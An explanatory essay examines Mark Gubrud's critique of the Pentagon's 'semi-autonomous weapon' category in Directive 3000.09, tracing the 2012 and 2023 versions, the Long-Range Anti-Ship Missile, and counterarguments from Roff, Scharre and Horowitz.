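# Mark Gubrud's "Killer Robots in Plato's Cave" and the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons

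## The Pentagon rule that Gubrud criticised

"Killer Robots in Plato's Cave", by the physicist and arms-control advocate Mark Gubrud, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 12 April 2015. At the time, 118 countries were convening in Geneva for their second meeting on lethal autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that can find and attack targets without a person's help. They met under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and still had no official definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

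Gubrud worried less about definitions than about the loss of human control over fateful decisions in war, and he thought a US policy was helping to bring it about. The United States had offered that policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" ("the directive"), to the first Geneva meeting as an example for others. The directive divides weapons into autonomous and semi-autonomous ones, and requires a special review by senior officials only for some of the autonomous ones. Gubrud argues that many of the weapons it classes as semi-autonomous, and so exempts from this review, also operate autonomously.

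### How the 2012 text sorts weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* on 21 November 2012. It applies to armed platforms with or without a crew, and to guided munitions that can select targets independently. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire.

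The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon that would attack unless somebody stopped it counts as autonomous, so the category includes human-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

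One old example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target and then dives into it. The Harpy targets enemy radars, and it has been able to detect and destroy them by itself since the early 1990s. This arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

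A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The glossary lists two kinds.

The broader kind covers weapons that automate tasks surrounding the decision to attack. Such a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition in its last moments of flight. A human must keep control over the decision to select the targets.

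The other kind consists of "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions. A homing missile or torpedo has a seeker, which is a sensor and processor that it uses to find its target and steer towards it. In some missiles the seeker locks on before firing, so the operator knows what it has found. In a lock-on-after-launch weapon the seeker finds the target only in flight, perhaps far out of the operator's sight. The directive counts these weapons as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are within the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area in which it can detect something. For instance, an operator might fire only on a recent position report and have the seeker switch on close to that position. This safeguard depends on how people plan the shot, and it can't guarantee that the seeker will find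 only the selected targets, because ships move and position reports go out of date.

All of this depends on the term "target selection", which the glossary defines only as the "determination" that a weapon is to attack an individual target or a specific group of targets. The definition doesn't specify how precisely, or how long before the attack, the operator must describe the target.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous one by what its users intend it to do. A missile that can choose among ships, but that its owners mean to fire only at a flotilla of their choosing, seems to fit both definitions. In practice the classification depends on intention, because the rules on review refer to how a weapon is "intended to be used".

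### The senior review

Any weapon whose intended use falls outside a short list of exemptions needs two rounds of approval from three officials: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. Gubrud calls them three senior military officials, though the two under secretaries are civilians.

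The officials first review a weapon before formal development begins, when there is a design but no finished weapon, so they must assess plans. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force". The weapon must complete its attacks in the time its operators intend, or else break off or ask for further instructions. It must be protected against failure and against hijacking by outsiders. There must also be a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic testing.

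The officials decide again before the weapon is fielded, and this time they need evidence. Tests must have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including against an enemy's attempts to defeat it. Operators must have training, controls they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Lawyers must have completed the full legal review.

The 2012 exemptions are these:

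- Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. Those on unmanned platforms must be designed so that, if communications fail, they do not go on to select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons for the local defence of manned bases and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They may not select humans as targets.
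- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against equipment.

In cases of "urgent military operational need", the three officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive all the review's requirements except the legal review.

For an offensive weapon that uses lethal force, the label largely determines which approval process applies. An anti-ship missile whose seeker switches on late in its flight could fall into either category with the same hardware, depending on how the navy intends to use it. The missile is semi-autonomous if the navy intends to fire it only at a particular flotilla that a commander has picked out, and it then goes through the ordinary purchasing process. If it is meant to fly over a stretch of sea and attack whatever warships it recognises there, it is autonomous, none of the exemptions applies, and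 the three officials must approve it twice.

Just Security describes a drone that is ambiguous in this way. The American arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius as a weapon that can carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. If so, users are operating the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it could be autonomous.

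The part of the military developing a weapon is the first to judge whether the weapon is semi-autonomous, because it is responsible for submitting the weapon for review. The 2012 text did not require it to record its reasons when it decided that no review was needed.

The directive's standards for testing, training and legal review also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, as does its phrase about appropriate human judgement. Gubrud therefore goes too far when he writes that these weapons get a "green light for immediate development, acquisition, and use". They do not need approval from three senior Pentagon officials, however, and it is fair to ask whether the weapons exempt from that requirement are really less worrying than those subject to it.

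### Neither a ban nor a "human in the loop"

The directive sets up a procedure by which officials can approve lethal autonomous weapons, and a second procedure for waiving the first. Many people have nevertheless taken it for a prohibition. Gubrud quotes a headline in which *Wired* promised that a human would always decide when a robot kills, and notes that the Pentagon itself denied having any moratorium.

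The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither the 2012 text nor its 2023 successor defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon's surroundings. Neither version contains the phrase "human in the loop", although some people believe the directive requires one, meaning a person who must approve each attack before it happens. A human "on the loop" only watches and can intervene.

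Officials still repeat this belief. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is defensible for semi-autonomous weapons, since an operator has to select the target at some stage, but it contradicts the definition of autonomous weapons, which need no further intervention. The official may have meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon, but that is also true of autonomous weapons, so it is little evidence of human control over what the weapon hits.

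Just Security makes a milder version of the claim, saying that on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. The text itself shows only that the military may not field such a weapon without senior approval or a waiver. There is little public information on whether anyone has given that approval.

### What is known about reviews

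In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that a 2019 Congressional Research Service report similarly found that no weapon was known to have gone through the process.

So, as far as outsiders could tell, the review meant to guard the development of autonomous weapons went unused for almost seven years. Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or officials had waived it for those that did. The first explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because under the directive any weapon the Pentagon classifies as semi-autonomous lacks the necessary autonomy. The Pentagon classified the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, Gubrud's main example, as semi-autonomous.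 The 2019 statement is therefore consistent with both Pentagon caution and Gubrud's view that the category is wide enough to absorb the difficult cases.

Later statements have been less informative. In September 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

### The 2023 reissue

An amendment of May 2017 changed only titles and references. The first real revision came on 25 January 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who by then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, led the work. He and Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 text, had earlier defended the semi-autonomous category against Gubrud. Horowitz told reporters, including Inside Defense, that the new version was "not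 a major policy change".

The two central definitions support his view. They are almost identical to those of 2012, except that "human operator" has become "operator", which the glossary still defines as a person. Lock-on-after-launch munitions still count as semi-autonomous on the same condition. The other changes are outside these definitions.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
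| Approval before fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Exempt semi-autonomous weapons | All, with a rule on lost communications for those on unmanned platforms | Only those with no mode intended to work autonomously; no separate rule on lost communications |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised local defence of manned bases and vehicles, but not against human targets | Also networked defence from another place, and defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment as the only target |
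| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as one particular tank formation |
| "Target selection" | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
| Waiver | Does not extend to the legal review | No such exception |

The new definition of a "specific target group" matters most for Gubrud's argument. It excludes general classes of targets and types of target, such as a particular model of tank. A drone that its operator sends to destroy any tank of a given model is therefore not semi-autonomous, however carefully the operator has described the model. The 2012 text left some doubt about this.

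It is unclear how the rule applies in some cases. One example, from Just Security, is a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area on the assumption that they belonged to the formation. The case is realistic, since vehicles under threat of attack do scatter.

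The rewording of "target selection" may have the opposite effect. A determination that something is to be attacked sounds like a command decision, whereas identification is closer to what a seeker does. But "identifying potential targets" is also one of the tasks a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, so the Pentagon still has to explain where the machine's identification ends and the operator's begins.

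Some of the other changes tighten the rule. A weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode now needs the review unless another exemption covers it. The department must also require its components to document any finding that a weapon is exempt, and a new working group can advise them on whether a weapon needs the review. But the waiver has become easier to request, because one official can now ask for it alone. The waiver provision also no longer rules out waiving the legal review. This may matter less than it seems, because another paragraph, which the waiver provision does not mention, separately requires legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

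### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also agree with the memorandum's general policy, which is to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while keeping AI systems reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not indicate whether the definitions or the senior review should change.

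A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego asked how the department would limit the danger if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz was calmer, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

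The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. Three weeks earlier, on 13 August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023. No news report of a new version appears to have followed by early December 2026. It is unclear whether the department has updated the directive, and the 2023 text is the latest version publicly known.

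## Gubrud's argument that semi-autonomous weapons are autonomous

The definitions that Gubrud criticised in 2015 are therefore still in force, almost word for word. He finds the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon "actually quite helpful", because it avoids free will and moral autonomy and depends only on whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. He objects to the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which he thinks covers many of the same machines.

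### Selecting a target before the search begins

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon do almost everything that an autonomous one can, from searching for targets to attacking them. Gubrud adds that it may prioritise potential targets, which goes slightly too far, since the directive only lets it rank targets that an operator has already selected. His argument still holds, because the directive reserves only selection for a person. The person can select targets before the weapon starts searching, and the weapon may then go off "on a hunting mission".

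Suppose a commander decides to sink a particular destroyer that a patrol aircraft saw an hour ago. The commander has selected an individual target, so a missile fired at it can count as semi-autonomous, as long as the planners have done what they can to keep other ships out of the seeker's view. After launch, the missile flies to the area, finds several ships, identifies the destroyer and attacks it, all without human intervention. An autonomous missile might do exactly the same things in the same order, and the difference would be how much the commander had decided beforehand.

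This makes it important to know what selecting a target means, which the 2012 text does little to clarify. Gubrud wonders whether it is a commander's decision, an operator's command to the weapon, or a "Go" in reply to a machine that has reported some targets. It is also unclear how an operator may specify the target. Gubrud lists name, type, location, physical description, allegiance, behaviour and urgency among the possibilities. An operator who tells the weapon to attack anyone behaving like an insurgent leaves it nearly everything to work out, far more than one who points to a single ship on a screen. And if the weapon finds a group of selected targets but can attack only one, something must then choose among them.

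Gubrud suspects that the answers will become more permissive as technology advances. As sensors and software improve, militaries can use looser descriptions, and nothing in the 2012 definition stops them. The 2023 reissue ruled out treating a general type of target, such as a model of tank, as a "specific target group", but it did not settle how far an operator may rely on location or behaviour to pick out a group.

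Gubrud uses the killer robot from the film *The Terminator* to illustrate the problem. If a weapon is semi-autonomous whenever a human nominates its target, he argues, then even the Terminator might qualify, provided it took its orders from a person rather than an evil computer. The robot has orders to kill a woman called Sarah Connor. It looks her up in the Los Angeles telephone book and kills other women of the same name before it finds her. Somebody selected its target, yet few people would say that a human controls the killing. The argument is a reduction to absurdity, because a definition that puts the Terminator among the less worrying weapons must be flawed.

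The Terminator example works better against the bare definition than against the whole directive. The directive accepts munitions that lock on after launch only if their users try to ensure that the seeker will encounter only the selected targets. A robot searching a city for someone it knows only by name would fail any similar test. In the *Bulletin*, Gubrud writes that the Terminator "might qualify" as semi-autonomous. That is easier to defend than a caption in his 2015 blog post from the Geneva meeting for *The New Atlantis*, which states that the Obama administration would define the Terminator as merely semi-autonomous.

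### The match score and Plato's cave

A defender of the category could reply that the human makes the decision and the weapon only carries it out. Scharre and Horowitz preferred not to use the word "decision" for anything a weapon does, because the word might raise murky questions about machine intelligence and free will. Gubrud thinks that machines do make decisions, as a matter of engineering and common sense.

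Gubrud describes what happens when an anti-ship missile approaches an unknown ship. An antenna collects radar waves, and a lens projects infrared light onto a sensor. The missile's computers process these signals, look for patterns and compare them with a database. They then calculate a score for how well the ship matches the criteria for attack. If the score passes a threshold, the missile attacks.

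A ship produces different signals from the front and from the side, and bad weather or enemy countermeasures can degrade them, so even the right ship will never match perfectly. If the threshold were complete certainty, the missile would never hit anything, so the designers must set it lower and accept that the missile may sometimes attack the wrong ship. A higher threshold protects more bystanders but lets more enemy ships escape. People choose the threshold in advance for every ship the missile might meet, and the missile decides in the sense that it applies this threshold to the particular ship in front of it.

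In 1988 the US Navy test-fired a Harpoon, an anti-ship missile with an early form of self-guidance. An Indian freighter had wandered into the test area, and the missile's seeker homed in on it instead of the target. The missile had no warhead, but it killed a crew member when it hit the ship's bridge, according to Gulf News' *'Smart bombs' that can pick whom to kill*, a reprint of a *New York Times* story by John Markoff.

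Gubrud's title refers to this gap between a target and its image. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only shadows and take them for the things themselves. Gubrud argues that anyone who aims a weapon is in a similar position, because they aim at an image that may or may not come from the enemy object somebody has decided to attack. When a weapon operates autonomously, the target that a distant human selected becomes what Gubrud calls a "Platonic ideal", a pure idea of a thing rather than the thing itself, and the weapon can aim only at images.

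In the Harpoon accident, the intended target, the image and the ship that was there did not all match. The navy had chosen a proper target, but this did not protect the freighter's crew, because the mistake came later, when the missile matched what it sensed to the target it was programmed to find.

Gubrud writes that humans can't escape the cave either, and a pilot can also mistake a freighter for a warship, so the allegory doesn't show that machines are worse than people at telling targets apart. He argues that selecting a target beforehand can't settle whether the object on the sensor is that target. Someone or something must judge this later, and once a homing missile has lost contact with its operators, only the missile can. Gubrud concludes that using such weapons "inevitably involves delegating fatal decisions to machines". He also calls this at least a partial abdication of human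 responsibility. That moral judgement needs its own defence, because one could accept that the missile decides something and still think the commander fully responsible for firing it.

### "Autonomy without mystery"

Gubrud instead treats autonomy as a simple operational fact, an approach he calls "autonomy without mystery". He considers a system autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, whatever its users intended. If it does what they wanted, it is still autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, and merely "hasn't malfunctioned (yet)".

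Gubrud calls a weapon operationally autonomous as soon as it no longer needs human intervention to complete an engagement. Many existing missiles fit this description, because the target is out of their seekers' range at launch and they must find it later in flight. A person may still have to load such a missile, choose its mission and fire it, but Gubrud classifies it only by what happens afterwards.

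A weapon that automates most of the targeting and firing process but waits for a human signal is nearly autonomous. For example, a gun might find, track and aim at an intruder, then wait for a guard to press a button. Gubrud worries that if such a weapon needs only a "Go", its owners could readily modify it to fire without one. He also argues that a guard who approves every target the machine selects isn't exercising meaningful control, even though a human is formally involved in every shot.

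Gubrud had already made the point about modification in a *Bulletin* article of September 2013. He wrote that removing the operator might take only a trivial change, "perhaps a hack", and that at least three companies were already selling systems of this kind. The article is available as *US killer robot policy* from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group of scientists to which he belonged.

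An inspector or engineer could apply this definition without knowing what a commander intended. Its disadvantage is that it is broad and also seems to cover a missile that only flies to fixed coordinates, which few people would call a killer robot. Gubrud accepts this and would have a treaty exempt such weapons, so his definition does not by itself determine which weapons are objectionable.

### The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile

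Gubrud's main example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), made by Lockheed Martin. It began as a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and the military sped up its development to meet an urgent request the US Pacific Fleet made in 2008.

Gubrud describes the missile as shown in a Lockheed Martin promotional video. It steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack and plans its final approach to defeat the ship's defences. It has no contact with humans throughout, though it may communicate with other missiles of its kind.

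A manufacturer's video is weak evidence, but official descriptions support the main point. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, a fiscal year 2024 report by the Pentagon's operational testing office, says that LRASM flies by satellite navigation to an initial point and then uses its own sensors to locate and identify the target. TWZ's 2025 article *Has The U.S. Been Firing AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles* says the missile has an infrared seeker and a built-in threat database that helps it sort possible targets.

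The missile had its first flight tests in 2013. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) reports that in one of them, a B-1 bomber launched an LRASM off southern California. Pilots directed the missile at first, but halfway to its destination it cut off communication and "decided which of three ships to attack". It struck an unmanned freighter 260 feet long. By another account, the missile detected all three ships and attacked only the one it had been told to attack. Both accounts may be right. The missile had to work out which ship was which, but this doesn't tell us how much of the choice of target its operators had left to it.

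At a DARPA robotics contest near Miami in December 2013, Gubrud asked officials whether LRASM was an autonomous weapon, which would have made it subject to senior review. They did not answer. Markoff later confirmed that the Pentagon regarded the missile as only semi-autonomous. According to the Gulf News reprint, the Pentagon held that humans were sufficiently represented in decisions about targeting and killing. DARPA and Lockheed Martin would not explain how the missile selects its targets, because the information was classified. Scharre, who had led the working group that wrote the directive, told Markoff it was "valid to ask if this crosses the line".

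The secrecy makes the classification hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether crews would send the missile after one particular ship or any warship of certain types.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) notes that the missile's "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" let it find specific targets from less precise information about their location. This seems to fit poorly with the directive's condition for lock-on-after-launch weapons. If the operator knows less about the target's position, the missile must generally search a larger area and may come across more ships that it has to rule out. The safeguard then depends less on how the shot is planned and more on the seeker's ability to recognise ships. That may still be safer than firing an older missile with a cruder seeker, but it moves part of the work of discrimination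 from people to the machine.

LRASM entered service on B-1 bombers in December 2018 and on the navy's Super Hornet fighters in November 2019. The navy fielded an improved version, LRASM 1.1, in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began. DOT&E reported that flight tests up to then had taken place in "benign" conditions, that more realistic conditions had been tested only in simulation, and that there was too little data to assess the missile's operational effectiveness. According to The Aviationist, LRASM 1.1 was still in initial operational testing in June 2026.

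If the Pentagon had classed LRASM as autonomous, the senior review would have required evidence from realistic tests before the navy fielded the missile, unless officials obtained a waiver. Officials might well have approved it anyway, because the Pacific Fleet needed it urgently.

The missile has since spread widely:

- A B-2 stealth bomber fired one for the first time in a live exercise on 27 June 2026, helping to sink a retired US warship in the western Pacific, as Air Data News (2026) reported. Until then the air force had not revealed that the B-2 could carry it, according to D'Urso (2026), in *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX*.
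- Australia declared an initial operational capability in September, as Satam (2026), in *Australia Achieves Initial Operational Capability With LRASM and JASSM-ER Missiles*, reported.
- The US Air Force is adding the missile to its B-52s, the last of its three current bomber types to get it, according to Newdick (2026), in *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles*.
- The US Navy has received its 500th LRASM, the Greek journalist Δημητράτος (2026), in *Τον 500ό αντιπλοϊκό πύραυλο μεγάλης εμβέλειας παρέλαβε το πολεμικό ναυτικό των ΗΠΑ*, reported on 2 December.

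It is unclear whether anyone has used LRASM in combat. In a budget document of 22 May 2025, the Pentagon requested money to replace missiles "expended" in operations connected with Israel. A defence official declined to give TWZ details. The document may be mistaken, since it names a version that was not due to enter service yet, and the Houthis in Yemen, the most likely opponents, had only small boats. US forces destroyed 50 Iranian naval vessels in the first ten days of the 2026 war with Iran. According to TWZ's *U.S. Striking Iranian Navy Ships With Ballistic Missiles*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited artillery, fighters, bombers and sea-launched missiles. The aircraft could have fired LRASM, but his description doesn't establish whether they did.

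### Heather Roff's route to a similar conclusion

Gubrud borrows the phrase "a distinction without a difference" from his colleague Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons. It comes, slightly altered, from the title of a Duck of Minerva blog post, *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (12 January 2015).

Roff divides a weapon's operation into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A semi-autonomous weapon automates some of them. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry robot, can detect a target by heat and motion but can't move or fire by itself, so Gubrud would presumably call it nearly autonomous. Fire-and-forget weapons are harder to classify. They navigate, move and fire by themselves and do part of the targeting, yet they count as semi-autonomous because a human chose the target earlier. Roff puts LRASM roughly in this group, but notes that it can choose among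 several ships that may be valid targets, and that it is unclear how this choice is made or who makes it.

Roff's main concern is later weapons that learn. If a human picks the data from which a weapon learns to recognise targets, a military might claim that a human selected the targets. Roff thinks this claim defies common sense, but she finds nothing in the directive to prevent it, because she believes the directive does not define "operator". The operator might then be the programmer, the airman who pushes the button or the commander who gives the order. In the extreme case, a military could classify any weapon as semi-autonomous just by calling it that.

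This part of Roff's argument is weaker than Gubrud's. The 2012 glossary does define a human operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which hardly describes a programmer who assembled training data years earlier. Roff writes that no autonomous weapons were in service at the time, and she argues that the distinction fails when people stretch the words "operator" and "selected" to cover learning machines. Gubrud counts many existing missiles as operationally autonomous, and he argues that the distinction already fails for any missile that has to find its target after launch.

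Roff also raises a legal problem that Gubrud's article leaves aside. Recognising a tank or a warship is not enough to justify attacking it, because whether a military object is a lawful target depends on things such as its location and use, and on whether the attack would bring a direct military advantage. She sees nothing in current weapons that takes this into account. A seeker could therefore identify its target correctly and still carry out an attack that had become unlawful since launch.

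In an earlier post for Duck of Minerva (2014), Roff describes two colleagues who disagreed about whether LRASM is autonomous. One said it is because it selects and engages a target, and the other said it isn't because a human selects the targets before launch. She thinks both were correct, and that the real question is whether there is "meaningful human control", a proposed standard for how much a person must know and decide before a weapon uses force. That depends partly on whether the weapon may attack anything in its search area or only targets that people have already identified, and on how large the area is. Human control is doubtful if the search area "ends up looking like the entire Pacific Ocean".

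Roff suggests examining the whole chain of decisions from the commander to the strike, instead of asking only whether a human is present. This could distinguish a missile that searches a few square miles for one ship from one that searches an ocean for any warship. Gubrud's definition puts both in the same class, and he would rely on treaty limits to treat them differently.

### How Gubrud came to the argument

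Gubrud had already considered homing missiles in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay dated 19 November 2012, two days before Carter signed the directive. Gubrud (2012) writes that missiles with target recognition can "arguably" be called autonomous, because they make at least some targeting decisions after release. He then treated them as a borderline case, and an awkward one for his own side. It seemed hard to object to a better seeker that would spare more bystanders, or to one that would abort the attack if it failed to recognise its target. But a missile that can abort is, in effect, deciding whether to kill. Gubrud answered that every line has a grey zone around it, and that the important thing is to draw the line somewhere.

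By September 2013, Gubrud had become more definite. In ICRAC's copy of that year's article, he argues that homing munitions become "de facto, fully autonomous" on launch. He also points out that the directive does not restrict the technology a seeker may use to find its target, which allows for weapons that search wide areas. He calls the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons "fuzzy and broken", and expects weapons to cross it "as a matter of course" as technology advances.

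In *Stopping killer robots*, Gubrud (2014) adopts the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons and warns that their development and use will expand vastly in the near future. In an email that Etopia News published shortly before the 2015 Geneva meeting, he writes that the arms race is already under way and consists almost entirely of weapons that fit the definition of "semi-autonomous". He criticises both the Pentagon and fellow campaigners, some of whom prefer to treat killer robots as future machines that everyone will recognise. He thinks that if they wait for such machines, the distinction will become impossible to define and people will say it is too late to stop the race.

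### Whether the line will hold

Several of Gubrud's claims follow from the directive's wording. An operator may select a target before the weapon begins its search, the 2012 text does not specify how, and there may be nobody to intervene when a missile finds its target in flight. But the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can still matter, because a commander who sends a missile after one identified ship has decided more than a commander who sends an identical missile after any warship in the area.

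Gubrud predicts that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons "will not hold against the advance of technology", though the directive's text can't prove this. He expects machines to make increasingly complicated decisions while the Pentagon continues to describe them as merely carrying out human intentions. This could happen without a change to the definition if officials accept looser and looser descriptions of a target as "selection".

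Some of the history counts against Gubrud, because the military once had a chance to let a machine choose its targets and did not take it. In the mid-2000s Lockheed Martin was developing the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small missile meant to roam over a battlefield and attack anything it recognised as a target, such as a tank or missile launcher. The air force ended the work in 2005, amid doubts about the missile's reliability, controllability and legality. Its successor, as Gubrud recounted in a 2013 article for ICRAC, was a larger missile with a two-way link to an operator. He thinks attitudes have changed since then, and cites growing spending on weapons that find and hit targets by themselves.

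The next version of LRASM, C-3, will have a larger database of targets and roughly twice the range, so it could search for more kinds of ship much further from its operators. But it will also be able to communicate beyond the line of sight, which might allow a person to check the target late in the flight. The navy has not said publicly whether it will use the link in this way.

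## The case for keeping the category, and where the two sides part

Scharre and Horowitz (2015) defended the category two months before Gubrud's article came out, in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz had been arguing with Gubrud since at least December 2014, so their paper answers some of his points in advance. They argue that a missile homing on a target somebody chose is importantly different from a weapon that searches for targets, even if the two carry equally good seekers.

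### Three meanings of autonomy

Scharre and Horowitz blame much of the confusion on the word "autonomy", which has three meanings. It can describe how a machine relates to the people in charge: whether it stops and waits for them, runs while they watch, or runs with no way for them to step in. It can describe how complex the machine is, from a tripwire to a robot that has taught itself to walk. Or it can refer to the task the machine performs alone. A landmine and a toaster are both simple and work unattended, and the mine is more worrying only because of its task.

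A weapon can be more sophisticated without people having less control over it. An anti-ship missile might steer around air defences and tell a cruiser from a tanker, but on this view it would still be semi-autonomous if a person had chosen the cruiser. This answers part of Gubrud's complaint about LRASM, since the missile's route-finding has little to do with who picks the target. It is a weaker answer to his point that the missile must recognise the ship by itself.

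The paper then sorts weapons by the human role in choosing targets. Homing missiles have a human "in the loop" because a person chose their targets. This is a generous use of the term, since it covers missiles that nobody can recall after launch. Air and missile defences such as Aegis and Patriot can have a human "on the loop". The machine picks out incoming threats by preset rules, and people can halt it, though perhaps not before its first mistaken shot. At least 30 countries had such defences or were developing them. A few weapons leave the human "out of the loop".

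Scharre and Horowitz base their revised definitions on whether a human has decided to engage the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the targets, or specific groups of them, "that a human has decided are to be engaged", while an autonomous weapon is intended to select and attack targets that no human has decided to engage.

Gubrud (2015) calls Scharre and Horowitz's new wording "little different from the old one", and it does leave open how precisely a human must have decided. But he doesn't mention a change that matters for his own argument. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, and the Pentagon kept "can" in 2023. Scharre and Horowitz instead write that the weapon is *intended* to do so, which removes the overlap between the official definitions by making both depend on intention.

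### How a homing weapon stays on its target

By 2015, homing weapons had been around for over seventy years. One of the first was the Wren, a German torpedo from the Second World War. A submarine crew would find an enemy ship and fire at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the ship's propeller. Crews did not fire it into empty ocean hoping it would find a target, because that would have wasted a torpedo. Scharre and Horowitz compare it to a rock or an arrow with a sensor to correct its aim.

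An air-to-air missile fired beyond visual range is a harder case, because the pilot never sees the other aircraft. A computer identifies it, typically from radar data. The pilot considers the overall situation, the aircraft's altitude and speed, and whether it sends the electronic signal that marks a friendly aircraft, then decides whether to attack. If the missile locks on only after launch, it has no data on that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker and searches for anything that fits its parameters.

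Only the timing and direction of such a shot connect the aircraft the pilot chose with the one the missile hits. Scharre and Horowitz think this connection is good enough. The seeker has a limited field of view and little time to search, and pilots follow procedures to ensure that only the intended targets are in view when it switches on.

They also claim that guided weapons have given people more control over the use of force. An air force that can hit one building, or one floor of it, no longer has to bomb a whole city. In an earlier article, excerpted by CNAS (2014), they credit precision-guided weapons with dramatically reducing civilian casualties and accuse some activists of blurring the distinction between these weapons and killer robots.

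The historical point is strong, but it doesn't support every kind of guided weapon equally. A person specifies where a satellite-guided bomb should go by giving it coordinates, and where a laser-guided bomb should go by marking the spot with a laser. The success of these bombs is only indirect evidence about missiles that must recognise a target on their own. Greater accuracy in such a missile gives people more control only if it has recognised the right target.

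### Weapons that search

Scharre and Horowitz's main contrast is between the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for and destroys radars, and the HARM, an American anti-radar missile. The Harpy's operator launches it without a particular radar in mind. It can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, so it has at least 2.7 hours in the air. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour. It is airborne for only about four and a half minutes, so a crew that fired one without a particular radar in mind would almost certainly waste it.

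This is their best argument. They concede that a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's, and that both weapons may recognise only a class of target. But the HARM searches for less time and over a smaller area, so its crew must know what they are shooting at.

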